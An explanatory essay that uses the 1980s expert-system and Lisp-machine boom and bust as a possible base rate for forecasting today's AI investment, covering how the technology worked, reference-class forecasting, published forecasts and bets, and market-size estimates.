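# The 1980s AI investment collapse as a base rate for forecasting AI today

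## The 1980s AI industry and what a base rate is

In the 1980s, companies and governments invested large sums in artificial intelligence. Much of the money went to expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic or configuring a computer. An industry grew, mostly in the United States, to sell these programs, the tools for writing them, and the special computers that ran them. Much of that industry collapsed from 1987 onward. Writers use the term "AI winter" for the period that followed and for other long declines in AI funding and interest, though they disagree about how many there have been.

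The commercial AI boom of the 1980s, which went wrong, is an obvious precedent for today's far larger investment in AI. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares that boom, in expert systems, with the present one in large language models, the text-trained programs behind today's chatbots, and considers how the present boom might end. Arguments like this rely on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has happened in a set of comparable past cases. To include the 1980s in a base rate, a forecaster needs to know what the AI industry sold, what happened to it, and which event counts as the collapse.

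### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the subject. The inference engine is a general program that works out what follows from them. Suppose a mechanic gives these four rules for a car that will not start:

1. If the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and is more than five years old, then replace the battery.
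3. If the battery is flat and is less than five years old, then the alternator is not charging it.
4. If the alternator is not charging the battery and the drive belt is loose, then tighten the belt.

A driver reports a silent starter, dim headlights, a one-year-old battery and a loose belt. An inference engine that works forward begins with these facts and looks for a rule whose conditions they meet. Rule 1 fits, so the engine adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. Rule 2 doesn't fit because of the battery's age. Rule 3 now fits because rule 1 supplied one of its conditions. The engine adds the alternator fault, which satisfies rule 4, and the program's advice is to tighten the belt. The engine has to chain rules together because no single rule connects dim headlights with a loose belt.

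MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, mostly worked in the opposite direction. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its method, backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works through the rules from right to left to find the data that would establish it. With the car, the engine would start from a possible repair, such as "replace the battery". To test it, the engine must establish whether the battery is flat, which leads to rule 1 and two questions for the driver, and then how old the battery is. The battery's age rules that repair out. The engine moves to rule 4, for which it already has most of the facts, and asks one last question, about the belt. This suits a consultation because the user supplies facts only when a possible conclusion requires them.

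Real rules were longer and less certain. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for which Eve Phillips interviewed many of the industry's founders, quotes a MYCIN rule with four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial, and the patient has serious burns. Its conclusion is only that there is "suggestive evidence" for one particular bacterium. MYCIN's builders therefore needed a way to pass uncertainty from one rule to the next, and used numerical "certainty factors".

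The four car rules also show the method's main weakness. If the driver left the headlights on all night, the program will still diagnose a faulty alternator, because it has no rule for headlights left on. Senator calls this brittleness, meaning that expert systems gave unreliable results at or beyond the edge of their rules.

### Shells, knowledge engineers and Lisp machines

The inference engine contains nothing specific to cars, so the same engine will diagnose boilers if the four car rules are replaced with forty about boilers. The Stanford group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and called the remaining reasoning part EMYCIN. An expert system sold without rules, for the buyer to fill in, is called a shell.

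Knowledge engineers filled the shell by interviewing specialists and turning what they knew into rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical essay in Communications of the ACM, describes the routine. The engineer interviewed the expert, drafted candidate rules, loaded them into the shell and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the expert what should change. MYCIN grew this way. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, kept a working prototype that could show the project's two physicians what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

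The programs were mostly written in Lisp, the language most AI researchers then used. MYCIN's builders chose it for two reasons. They could change a rule and test it immediately without recompiling the program, and Lisp treats programs and data alike, so rules could run as part of the program and also be inspected and edited. But Lisp programs were slow and needed a lot of memory on ordinary computers. Starting in 1974, Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others at MIT's AI laboratory built a computer specifically to run them. Commercial workstations based on that design, called Lisp machines, had windows, a mouse and programming tools that few other computers offered in 1980.

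Each of these products created a need for the others. A shell came without any knowledge in it, so a company that bought one needed knowledge engineers, either its own or the seller's. Early shells were commonly written in Lisp, so the company also needed Lisp programmers and, for serious work, a machine that ran Lisp at a tolerable speed. Sellers therefore began to offer more than one of these products. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the two hardware companies that came out of the MIT laboratory, began selling an expert system for industrial process control. Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines and, from 1985, also hired out knowledge engineers.

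The dependence ran in both directions, since a customer who gave up on expert systems had little further use for the workstation. According to Phillips, software firms that started in standard languages or left Lisp early did better than those that delayed. When a maker of Lisp machines and a seller of Lisp shells got into trouble in the same few years, they were not independent evidence about AI businesses in a count of failures, because both depended on the same platform.

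### From 1980 to 1993

The first companies came out of university laboratories. Phillips dates Lisp Machines Inc., its rival Symbolics, and IntelliCorp to 1980. Stanford researchers founded IntelliCorp to sell genetics software, and it later sold shells. Teknowledge, which also had Stanford roots, followed in 1981.

Competition from Japan then gave the industry a sales argument. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which Phillips dates from 1981, brought together government, companies and universities to try to make AI a reality by 1992. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a co-founder of both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning Americans that Japan would overtake them. Public money followed. Britain started its Alvey programme in 1983, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative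 the same year.

Excitement about AI peaked from 1984 to 1986. Symbolics went public in November 1984, large corporations set up AI groups, and the main AI conference came to resemble a trade show. But Phillips found that newspapers declared AI out of favour with investors in early 1985, then listed it among the likeliest growth areas a few months later.

The decline began with Lisp machines. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Phillips writes that by then everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp software for much less money. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of Strategic Computing. The rest of the decline was slow. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics, after several changes of management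 and a short return to profit, filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. The two bankruptcies were almost six years apart, so whether the hardware business "collapsed within three years of the peak" depends on which one a forecaster counts as the end.

### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a method of forecasting from past cases that the British government adopted in 2004 for large transport projects. The forecaster first picks a reference class, which is the set of past cases to compare the present case with. The forecaster then finds the spread of outcomes in that class and places the new case within it.

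The reference class for roads contained 172 finished projects. In 80 per cent of them, the final cost was no more than 32 per cent above the estimate, so the base rate for a larger overrun was about one in five. Planners who estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million and accept a 20 per cent risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. They need £115 million if they accept a 50 per cent risk, and £145 million if they accept only a 10 per cent risk. The calculation uses no information about the motorway's soil, contractor or route.

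The calculation is an example of the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, whereas the inside view forecasts from the details of the case at hand. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who drew the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrates it with a mistake of his own. He was on a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year's work, each member wrote down how much longer the team would need, and the estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the book took eight years.

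Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. The better argument for the outside view is that it gives a rough range, which the forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the case. Flyvbjerg lets planners go below the standard uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their colleagues did in the past projects. Similarly, the British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires the allowance for optimism to take an outside view, based on statistics from similar projects.

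A base rate depends on the choice of reference class. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries and reports average cost overruns, after inflation, of 24 per cent for roads, 40 per cent for rail and 85 per cent for dams. On those averages, an estimate of £100 million implies a final cost of £124 million for a road and £185 million for a dam. Roads and dams are easy to tell apart, but it is far from obvious whether today's AI companies belong with expert system sellers, railways, internet start-ups or none of them.

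Flyvbjerg's conditions for a reference class are harder to meet for AI than for roads. The class must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, and Flyvbjerg concedes that suitable precedents are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. The method may also miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. A forecaster can get a distribution from 172 roads, but the 1980s alone provide one case, and one collapse out of one boom gives a rate of 100 per cent that nobody should believe. Selection can also bias the record. Flyvbjerg and Bester think their overruns are probably too low, because badly run projects often release no data. A list of past technology booms may instead overstate the rate of collapse, since people remember the crashes.

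### Three meanings of "collapse"

To count the 1980s as a collapse, we first need to define "collapse". In the best-known warning of the time, given at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case that some researchers were already calling an "AI winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the speech. In McDermott's scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative fails because its vehicles do not work, Japan's government gives up on computing, every start-up goes under, the big corporations lose interest, research money dries up, and researchers rename their projects to avoid the word AI. McDermott thought this unlikely. Because these events can happen separately, a base rate should count them separately.

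An investment collapse is a fall in yearly AI spending of at least half from its peak. Senator writes that research funding and commercial investment both shrank significantly after the expert systems boom, but a significant fall may be less than half. The answer also depends on which spending is counted, such as sales of Lisp machines or worldwide research budgets. Communications of the ACM notes that AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. McDermott's last detail also matters here, because if researchers drop the name "AI" but keep their grants, the statistics will show a fall in AI spending even though the same research is still funded.

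An industry collapse is the failure, sale or change of business of most companies that sold AI. The 1980s meet this definition most clearly, especially in Lisp machines. In 1999 Phillips could still find most of the software firms in some form, often as part of a larger company or selling something other than general-purpose shells. Firms that survived in these ways count towards the collapse.

The evidence suggests that the collapse of the 1980s AI industry did not bring a progress stall, a period of years in which the abilities of the best AI systems hardly improve. Yann LeCun joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, a year after the first Lisp machine bankruptcy, and worked there on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits that work with character recognition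 that American banks soon used to process cheques, and adds that the cheap computers that undercut expert systems gave neural networks the computing power they needed. A second historical essay in Communications of the ACM describes the field's turn to probabilistic methods and the revival of neural networks, which until recently were more often called machine learning than AI. The evidence is not conclusive, because neural networks were out of academic fashion for much of the 1990s and lacked the data to do most of what they do now. But the systems that improved after 1987 were mostly not the ones the failed companies had sold, so a forecaster who judged progress by the fate of those companies would have missed them.

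## Four views of what the 1980s says about today

People who compare today's AI boom with the 1980s have come to at least four conclusions. Some expect the boom to end the same way. Others think the comparison fails because today's systems work and earn money. A third group thinks that AI funding could fall while progress continues, or that progress could slow without a crash. A fourth doubts that anyone can estimate how often AI booms collapse from one unusual episode. Few of them have given probabilities, and most who have did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members like to publish forecasts and bet on them. The probabilities therefore come from a small, self-selected group.

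### A repeat of the 1980s

The case for a repeat of the 1980s collapse starts from the gap between what AI companies promise and what their systems reliably do. William Eden made this case in a Twitter thread, which Erich Grunewald summarised in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023). Eden thought the market looked like "a classic bubble scenario" and expected another AI winter.

Eden's main complaint was that the systems were too unreliable, and too hard to inspect, for work that matters. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Eden argued that each extra nine is far harder to reach than the last, and that self-driving cars had been expected soon for more than a decade. Small differences in reliability matter most in long tasks. If a system gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it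 completes the task without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so about 90 per cent of the time. Eden concluded that most of the economy's value lies in work that needs more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Eden also did not expect the systems to improve much. He thought computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold, which would not be enough for human-level AI without a new approach. He expected thin profits too, because AI seemed best suited to cheap, low-stakes work. He estimated that a chatbot's answer cost three to five times as much as a Google search, and in web search a 10 per cent improvement counts as a major success.

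Expert systems disappointed their buyers in similar ways. They were brittle and expensive to maintain, and Senator notes that they often handled only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illness well did little for doctors, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

Grunewald's summary gives no probability from Eden, but a forum member called Remmelt did offer one. In a comment of 20 August 2024 in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt (2024) put the chance of a large fall in AI investment within five years at 80 per cent or more. He also expected AI companies' shares to crash, and both slumps to last at least three months, because the industry was spending more than $600 billion a year on infrastructure and staff, with relatively little revenue and no profit at the major AI developers.

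Remmelt then revised the number six times in seven months. He raised it to 90 per cent in October 2024 and lowered it to 80 in November. In February 2025 he cut it to 40 per cent because he had underestimated how quickly technology executives would gain influence over the US government. By mid-March he was back up to 70 per cent, because Microsoft had cancelled data centre deals and he thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only a marginal improvement after 18 months of work. The drop from 90 to 40 per cent in four months suggests that he found the evidence hard to weigh.

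Some more cautious observers later moved towards this view. In 2024, Andrew Odlyzko, an emeritus professor of mathematics who studies past bubbles, dismissed the idea of an AI bubble because he thought an expensive failure at a company as big as Google, Microsoft or Meta would not devastate the wider economy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by January 2026 he thought investment had outgrown those companies' capacity. The three historians interviewed for Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) agreed that AI was in a bubble.

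Professional investors have also become warier. Stringham's *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) cites Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers. A record net 38 per cent said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52 per cent thought at least one of the biggest suppliers of AI infrastructure would announce a spending cut within six months. But a cut by one company would be much smaller than the retreat of the late 1980s. Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, welcomes the scepticism as a reality check.

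Eden's claim that the systems would not get much better has held up worst. In August 2024 Remmelt quoted a doctoral researcher who was 80 per cent certain that existing techniques could not do reasoning and planning efficiently, and who doubted that investment would last if the leading companies failed to deliver them. The companies have since delivered both. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that present methods may one day stop producing gains, credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success" in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026).

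### The comparison fails because today's systems work

In a reply to Eden on 27 March 2023, Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 per cent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. Grunewald, who researches AI governance, disclosed that a winter would probably end that job but would also be a relief, because humanity is unprepared for much more powerful AI.

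Grunewald argues that the earlier winters happened because AI failed to produce impressive results, and that money would have kept coming even in a recession if it had. Expert systems had some success, but much less than modern AI and with none of its momentum. Grunewald roughly estimates that the hardware of 2023 gave between one and ten million times as much computing per dollar as Lisp machines. If this explanation is right, the chance of another winter depends mostly on whether today's systems meet investors' expectations.

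Grunewald thought the unreliability that worried Eden was partly an illusion. People judge AI by the newest things it can do, which it does badly at first, and stop paying attention to older tasks once it does them well. In an earlier test, GPT-3 failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. About two years later, Grunewald tried the same task on ChatGPT, which sorted all five lists correctly. The sample is tiny, but the change is too large to be luck.

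Self-driving cars were a harder case, because driving combines many subtasks and a failure in any of them can be dangerous. Still, Grunewald found no collapse in funding. Investors put more than $12 billion into the field in 2021, above its yearly average for the previous decade, despite years of missed promises. Chatbots are also an easier case, since people will use them for many tasks in which mistakes do little harm.

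Grunewald worked from an outside estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $1.60 a month for each of its 13 million users, against a subscription price of $20. Grunewald expected ChatGPT to be profitable within one to two years. OpenAI, its maker, reportedly expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024, and by Remmelt's figures it took in $3.7 billion and lost about $5 billion. So Grunewald was right about demand. ChatGPT may still have covered its own running costs despite the company's loss, because OpenAI also pays to develop new models.

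The fall in investment that Grunewald defined has not happened. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had pledged a record $320 billion in capital expenditure for 2025, much of it for AI. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, to about 2.7 times its current level. The companies have made these commitments on the assumption that AI will soon earn far more than it does today.

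Critics on the forum mostly attacked Grunewald's definition of a winter. A commenter called titotal guessed that the dot-com crash would have met it, even though internet use kept growing afterward. On that definition, titotal put the chance of a winter above 30 per cent. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher still, because investment rises and falls with the economy. Grunewald conceded that the definition was loose and said it was meant to be generous to Eden.

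Grunewald's test for an AI winter, a 50 per cent fall in investment, is loose. Grunewald's own footnote says that corporate AI investment fell by 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, a period that is not generally remembered as a winter. The test also ignores how high the peak was. If yearly spending rose from $100 billion to $300 billion and then fell to $150 billion, that would count as a winter, even though spending would still be 50 per cent higher than at the start.

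In May 2025 Remmelt bet on the question with Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who held a version of Grunewald's view. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant at least two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at the AI developer Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI's revenue would have had to fall by more than half from its 2024 level to meet its threshold.

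Abramovitch put the chance at about 4 per cent, mostly to allow for fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies. He thought AI products had found customers who would keep paying. Remmelt started at about one in four but cut this to one in eight within two weeks, because he could not imagine so many paying customers leaving.

### Money and progress can come apart

The third view is that a boom can collapse financially without the technology failing. Remmelt still expected a crash, and he thought the most likely kind was one in which investors stopped funding the AI companies' losses while most subscribers stayed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made compatible remarks in August 2025. Fortune reported that he agreed investors were overexcited and also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

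The 1980s offer some support for this view. After the Lisp machine companies failed, neural networks improved and the older techniques stayed in use. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?*, the curator Marc Weber noted that past busts made the term "AI" toxic while companies went on using the technology. Another speaker, Jerry Kaplan, co-founded Teknowledge, which helped start the expert systems boom.

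The other version of this view reverses the order of events, and progress slows without any crash. In a reply to Grunewald, a commenter called aogara pointed out that spending on training runs had grown about tenfold every two years, a pace that would reach $100 billion per run by 2032 and could not go on much longer. Aogara argued that progress would slow even if spending only stopped growing, because improvements would then have to come from better methods and cheaper chips alone. In February 2024 aogara seemed less sure that spending growth had to stop, adding "Or can it?" with a link to news that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips.

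These two versions are consistent only if "progress" means different things in each. The dot-com example is about how many people use a technology, which can grow while investment falls. Aogara's argument is about the abilities of the best systems, which may depend on ever larger budgets. A forecaster could expect an investment collapse to delay the next big improvement in chatbots without changing how many people use them.

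Progress might also slow for reasons unrelated to money. Brooks compares today's learning methods with steam power, which pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, powered profitable ocean crossings from about 1838 and drove turbines from 1884. Around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems, such as powering cars and aeroplanes, although it still generates much of the world's electricity. Brooks thinks the same could happen to neural networks and that nobody can know when. In Titotal's similar "AI autumn", investment holds steady, people keep using AI for what it does well, some problems stay unsolved and the hype fades. Titotal thought this outcome very likely, and Grunewald agreed that it was a real possibility.

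### One odd episode cannot set a rate

A forecaster could accept all this and still object that the 1980s are a single, peculiar case. The essay in Communications of the ACM supports that objection by arguing that the "first AI winter" of the 1970s never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through that decade despite prominent critics. Grunewald and Senator both count two winters, but if the essay is right, there was only one, and it followed a bubble that depended heavily on government money and fear of Japan.

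The essay also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas of doubtful practicality, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Expert systems failed because of a problem specific to them, the need to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts. By 1989 the computer maker DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. A reference class containing both industries would have one collapse in two cases.

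Dismissing the 1980s crash as a sample of one removes one reason for a high probability, but it doesn't support a low one such as Grunewald's 5 per cent. AI's several decades of unmet promises are another reason for a high probability. A later column in the same series, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's long history, apart from the brief success of the expert system industry. Programs that impressed people on toy laboratory problems failed to scale up to practical use.

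Warren and Gildea instead look at many cases, using Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of the booms in the study needed a large physical buildout. Three in four of these ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The three-in-four rate is close to Remmelt's 70 per cent, but it measures something different, since shareholders can lose more than half their money while companies go on spending. Also, in the typical bust in the study, companies had built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies have so far not done.

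### Senator's three endings

Senator, whose paper came out on 14 March 2026, draws on each of these positions. Senator says a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, the technology cannot meet inflated expectations, so research funding dries up, companies shut down pilot projects, and researchers drop the term "AI" from their proposals. In realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do and use it as one component of larger systems. In explosion, the boom was justified and the technology transforms the world.

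Senator classifies expert systems as disillusionment and the internet as explosion, "with growing pains" after the hype of the late 1990s. The dot-com crash was severe enough that titotal thought it met Grunewald's test for a winter, yet Senator counts the internet among the booms that proved justified. An investment collapse can therefore happen even in Senator's most optimistic outcome.

Senator describes two extreme paths for AI and a middle one. On one extreme path, companies reach human-level AI by making current models larger, and a superhuman intelligence might then threaten humanity. On the other, companies race to release systems whose risks they do not understand and cause a disaster. Governments respond with sweeping regulation, and funding dries up. On the middle path, the bubble deflates slowly and large models become one more tool. Senator thinks, and hopes, that the middle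 path is far more likely, but gives no probability.

Senator offers no example of an AI boom that ended this way. Expert systems did reach the modest role Senator has in mind, since rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database software, and shells moved to ordinary personal computers. But in Senator's own scheme, their boom ended in disillusionment. Today's models could likewise become ordinary tools after either a soft landing or a crash, and the difference would matter a great deal to investors.

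Different parts of the AI boom may also end differently. Senator placed generative AI just short of the peak of Gartner's "hype cycle", a model in which expectations for a technology rise, crash and then recover to a realistic level. Stringham uses the same model but thinks it is a mistake to place all of AI at one point on it. Much of the money has already moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, so disappointment with one product may not spread to the next.

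### Where the views part

The stated probabilities differ partly because the forecasters were predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | March 2023 | Yearly global AI investment falls by at least half by 2030 | 5% |
| titotal | March 2023 | The same | More than 30% |
| Remmelt | March 2025 | Large falls in AI investment and share prices, each lasting at least three months, by August 2029 | 70% |
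| Remmelt, on the bet | May 2025 | Two of the three revenue tests met by the end of 2026 | About 12% |
| Abramovitch | May 2025 | The same | About 4% |

Remmelt's two numbers are from the same spring and are consistent, because customers can keep paying after investors leave. Grunewald and titotal disagree much more directly, because they were judging the same event.

Even the depth of the original fall is disputed. Grunewald gives the winter's traditional dates, 1987 to 1993, while Communications of the ACM describes a slump of two decades. Its evidence includes how often books mention AI, which by 2010 had fallen to less than a third of its peak, but spending may have followed a different path. If yearly spending on AI never halved after 1987, the 1980s would fail Grunewald's test, and forecasters could not use them as an example of an investment collapse.

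Who funds AI matters because some funders can wait longer than others for a return. In 2024 Remmelt himself said that AI differed from the dot-com years in that Google and Microsoft could pay for it out of other profitable businesses. Odlyzko changed his mind because he came to doubt that these companies could still carry the cost, and Warren and Gildea find that outside money, much of it debt, now funds the buildout.

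Hardware was the weak point in the 1980s, when general-purpose workstations undercut specialised machines that companies made in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. Senator points out that today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest corporations and fit into ordinary computing infrastructure. Remmelt worries about a cheap model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rather than a cheap chip. A price war could hurt the companies that sell models and still leave plenty of demand for chips.

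Eden and Grunewald disagree mainly about whether the systems deliver, and the evidence from companies that use AI is mixed. Senator cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function, and an MIT project that found 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Both findings can be true, because a company can drop most of its experiments and keep the one that works.

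Forecasters also disagree about whether AI progress depends on investment. Grunewald thinks useful results attract investment, so an AI winter would most likely start when AI stopped becoming more useful. In aogara's view, investment produces the results, so budget limits would come first and disappointment would follow. The early warning sign would be stagnant systems if Grunewald is right, and flat spending while systems were still improving if aogara is right.

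The choice of cases can change the answer more than any of these points. The 1980s AI boom alone gives one collapse in one case, adding relational databases gives one in two, and the buildout booms give about three in four. AI investment also fell 49 per cent in 2015 without ending the boom.

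## How much money the 1980s industry made and lost

Grunewald's 50 per cent test for an AI winter requires peak and trough figures, which are hard to establish for the 1980s. For 1985 alone, estimates of the AI business range from $74 million to about $1 billion, mostly because the estimators counted different things. Estimates with similar scopes agree fairly well, and they show the industry's software and services sales nearly doubling every year until 1987, then barely growing for three years. Lisp machine sales probably fell by more than half.

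### One purchase, several totals

According to *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT, the most expensive tools for building expert systems cost $80,000, and a workstation to run them cost another $30,000 per user. Suppose a bank bought one of each and paid two programmers $75,000 a year each to write the rules. The bank would spend $260,000 in the first year. An estimate of AI software sales would include $80,000 of that, and an estimate of Lisp machine sales would include $30,000. The $150,000 in salaries would not count as revenue for any vendor.

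Adding investment to revenue could also count some dollars twice. If the toolmaker had developed its product with venture capital, an estimate of AI investment would include that money. But the toolmaker probably spent some of it on Lisp machines, so those dollars would also be part of a hardware company's revenue.

INPUT counted $65 million of user spending on AI software in 1984 and expected $115 million in 1985. These figures cover expert systems, the tools for building them, AI programming languages, and programs that interpret typed or spoken English. They include packaged software, services, and complete systems installed for a customer, but not Lisp machines sold separately. Professional services, meaning specialists hired to do the work, made up $68 million (59%) of the 1985 forecast.

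Phillips gives $74 million for expert systems alone in 1985 and $85 million for Lisp machines. Adding the $85 million for machines to INPUT's $115 million makes $200 million, not far from the $250 million a year that Associated Press reporter Wetlaufer (1986) reported in January 1986 for the whole American business.

The Spang Robinson Report (1988), a trade newsletter, split the industry's 1987 revenue into six categories. Expert system tools brought in $139 million, natural language programs $49 million, AI programming languages $51 million and services $150 million. Hardware brought in $170 million for "symbolic processors", which were essentially Lisp machines, and $81 million for general workstations used for AI. The total was $640 million, or $389 million without the hardware.

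Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) is much narrower. Its editor, Paul Harmon, estimated what American sellers of expert system tools earned from the tools and related consulting. He left out hardware, ready-made expert systems, and consulting by ordinary software houses, which he guessed at more than $20 million a year. He asked vendors for their figures, promised them anonymity, and adjusted the answers until they were roughly consistent. The newsletter warned, "We don't believe that any specific number is correct," but expressed confidence in the overall picture.

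### The estimates, year by year

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $65m | AI software and services | INPUT |
| 1985 | $115m | The same, estimated during the year | INPUT |
| 1985 | $74m | Expert systems only | Phillips |
| 1985 | $85m | Lisp machines only | Phillips |
| 1985 | About $250m | US AI business, as reported in January 1986 | Wetlaufer |
| 1985 | About $1bn | "Investment", with no source given | Senator |
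| 1986 | $200m | AI software and services, forecast in 1985 | INPUT |
| 1986 | $200m | Lisp machines only, published in August 1986 | Phillips |
| 1987 | $640m | Software, services and hardware | Spang Robinson Report |
| 1987 | $389m | The same without hardware | Spang Robinson Report |
| 1987 | $170m | Lisp machines only | Spang Robinson Report |
| 1988 | $88m | US sellers of expert system tools, including their consulting | Cutter Information Corp. |
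| 1989 | $105m | The same | Cutter Information Corp. |
| 1989 | $1.29bn | Software, services and hardware, forecast in 1988 | Spang Robinson Report |
| 1990 | $131m | US sellers of expert system tools, forecast in January 1990 | Cutter Information Corp. |
| 1990 | About $400m | AI industry revenue, scope unclear | Phillips, from The Wall Street Journal |

Of the two $200 million figures for 1986, INPUT's covers software and services, and Phillips's covers Lisp machines. Together they suggest an industry of about $400 million. But both are partly forecasts, because INPUT made its estimate a year early and Phillips's source published the other with five months of 1986 still to go.

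Estimates of similar scope put sales of software and services at $65 million in 1984, $115 million in 1985, $200 million in 1986 and $389 million in 1987. The last increase is less certain than the others because it compares estimates from two different firms.

The $640 million for 1987 is the best figure for the industry's sales near its peak. US output that year was about $4.9 trillion, so AI sales were about 0.013 per cent of it, or 13 cents in every $1,000. If the $640 million included some foreign sales, the share was lower. Senator's $1 billion would be about 0.023 per cent of US output in 1985.

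### Why the figures conflict

Hardware was about two-fifths of the 1987 total, and Lisp machines alone were about a quarter. Dedicated machines are fairly easy to count, but a general workstation bought for AI is identical to one bought for engineering, so estimates depend on the makers' guesses about their customers. Sun Microsystems traditionally claimed that 5 per cent of its revenue came from AI-related sales, according to a newsletter extract shared in *Suns and AI, an article FYI* (Roberts, 1989).

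At the start of 1989, Harmon estimated 1988 sales of mid-priced tools at 4,500. A year later he cut the estimate to 3,500 because he had found that some of the sales were European.

Cutter reported that its figures were about half those of the British research firm Ovum. Harmon thought Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences, which let a company use many copies for a single negotiated fee. Multiplying copies by the list price overstates revenue.

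Harmon's own figures also contain errors. The newsletter's text says mid-priced tools earned about $30 million in 1989, but its summary table lists $23.5 million. The table's 1990 components add up to $141 million, but the printed total is $131 million. These errors are small compared with the gap between Harmon's and Ovum's figures, but they are large enough that year-to-year changes of a few per cent mean little.

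Spending inside companies most likely explains Senator's figure of about $1 billion in 1985, since vendors' sales account for only $200 million to $250 million of it. Senator calls the figure investment and names IBM, Digital Equipment, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors among the companies that built systems for their own use.

Lisp programmers' pay gives a rough check on the rest. In 1988 the US Commerce Department estimated that there were 2,000 to 3,000 of them, each earning $50,000 to $100,000 a year, according to a newsletter summary in *AIList V6 #68* (1988), an issue of an online bulletin for AI researchers. That puts their combined pay at $100 million to $300 million a year. Some worked for vendors, whose sales already cover their pay. Even if we use the $300 million figure and ignore this overlap, sales and Lisp salaries total about $550 million. The other $450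 million would have to be spending on managers, specialists' time, other programmers, ordinary computers and government research. That is possible, but the $1 billion can't be a measure of sales.

The value of in-house systems could also be much larger than any vendor's revenue. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a 1984 conference at which someone from United Airlines said the airline's self-built flight-pricing system brought in more than $100 million a year. The analyst who wrote the account assumed this was a slip of the tongue, though others in the audience believed it. If it was true, that one system brought in more in a year than the whole expert systems market sold in 1985.

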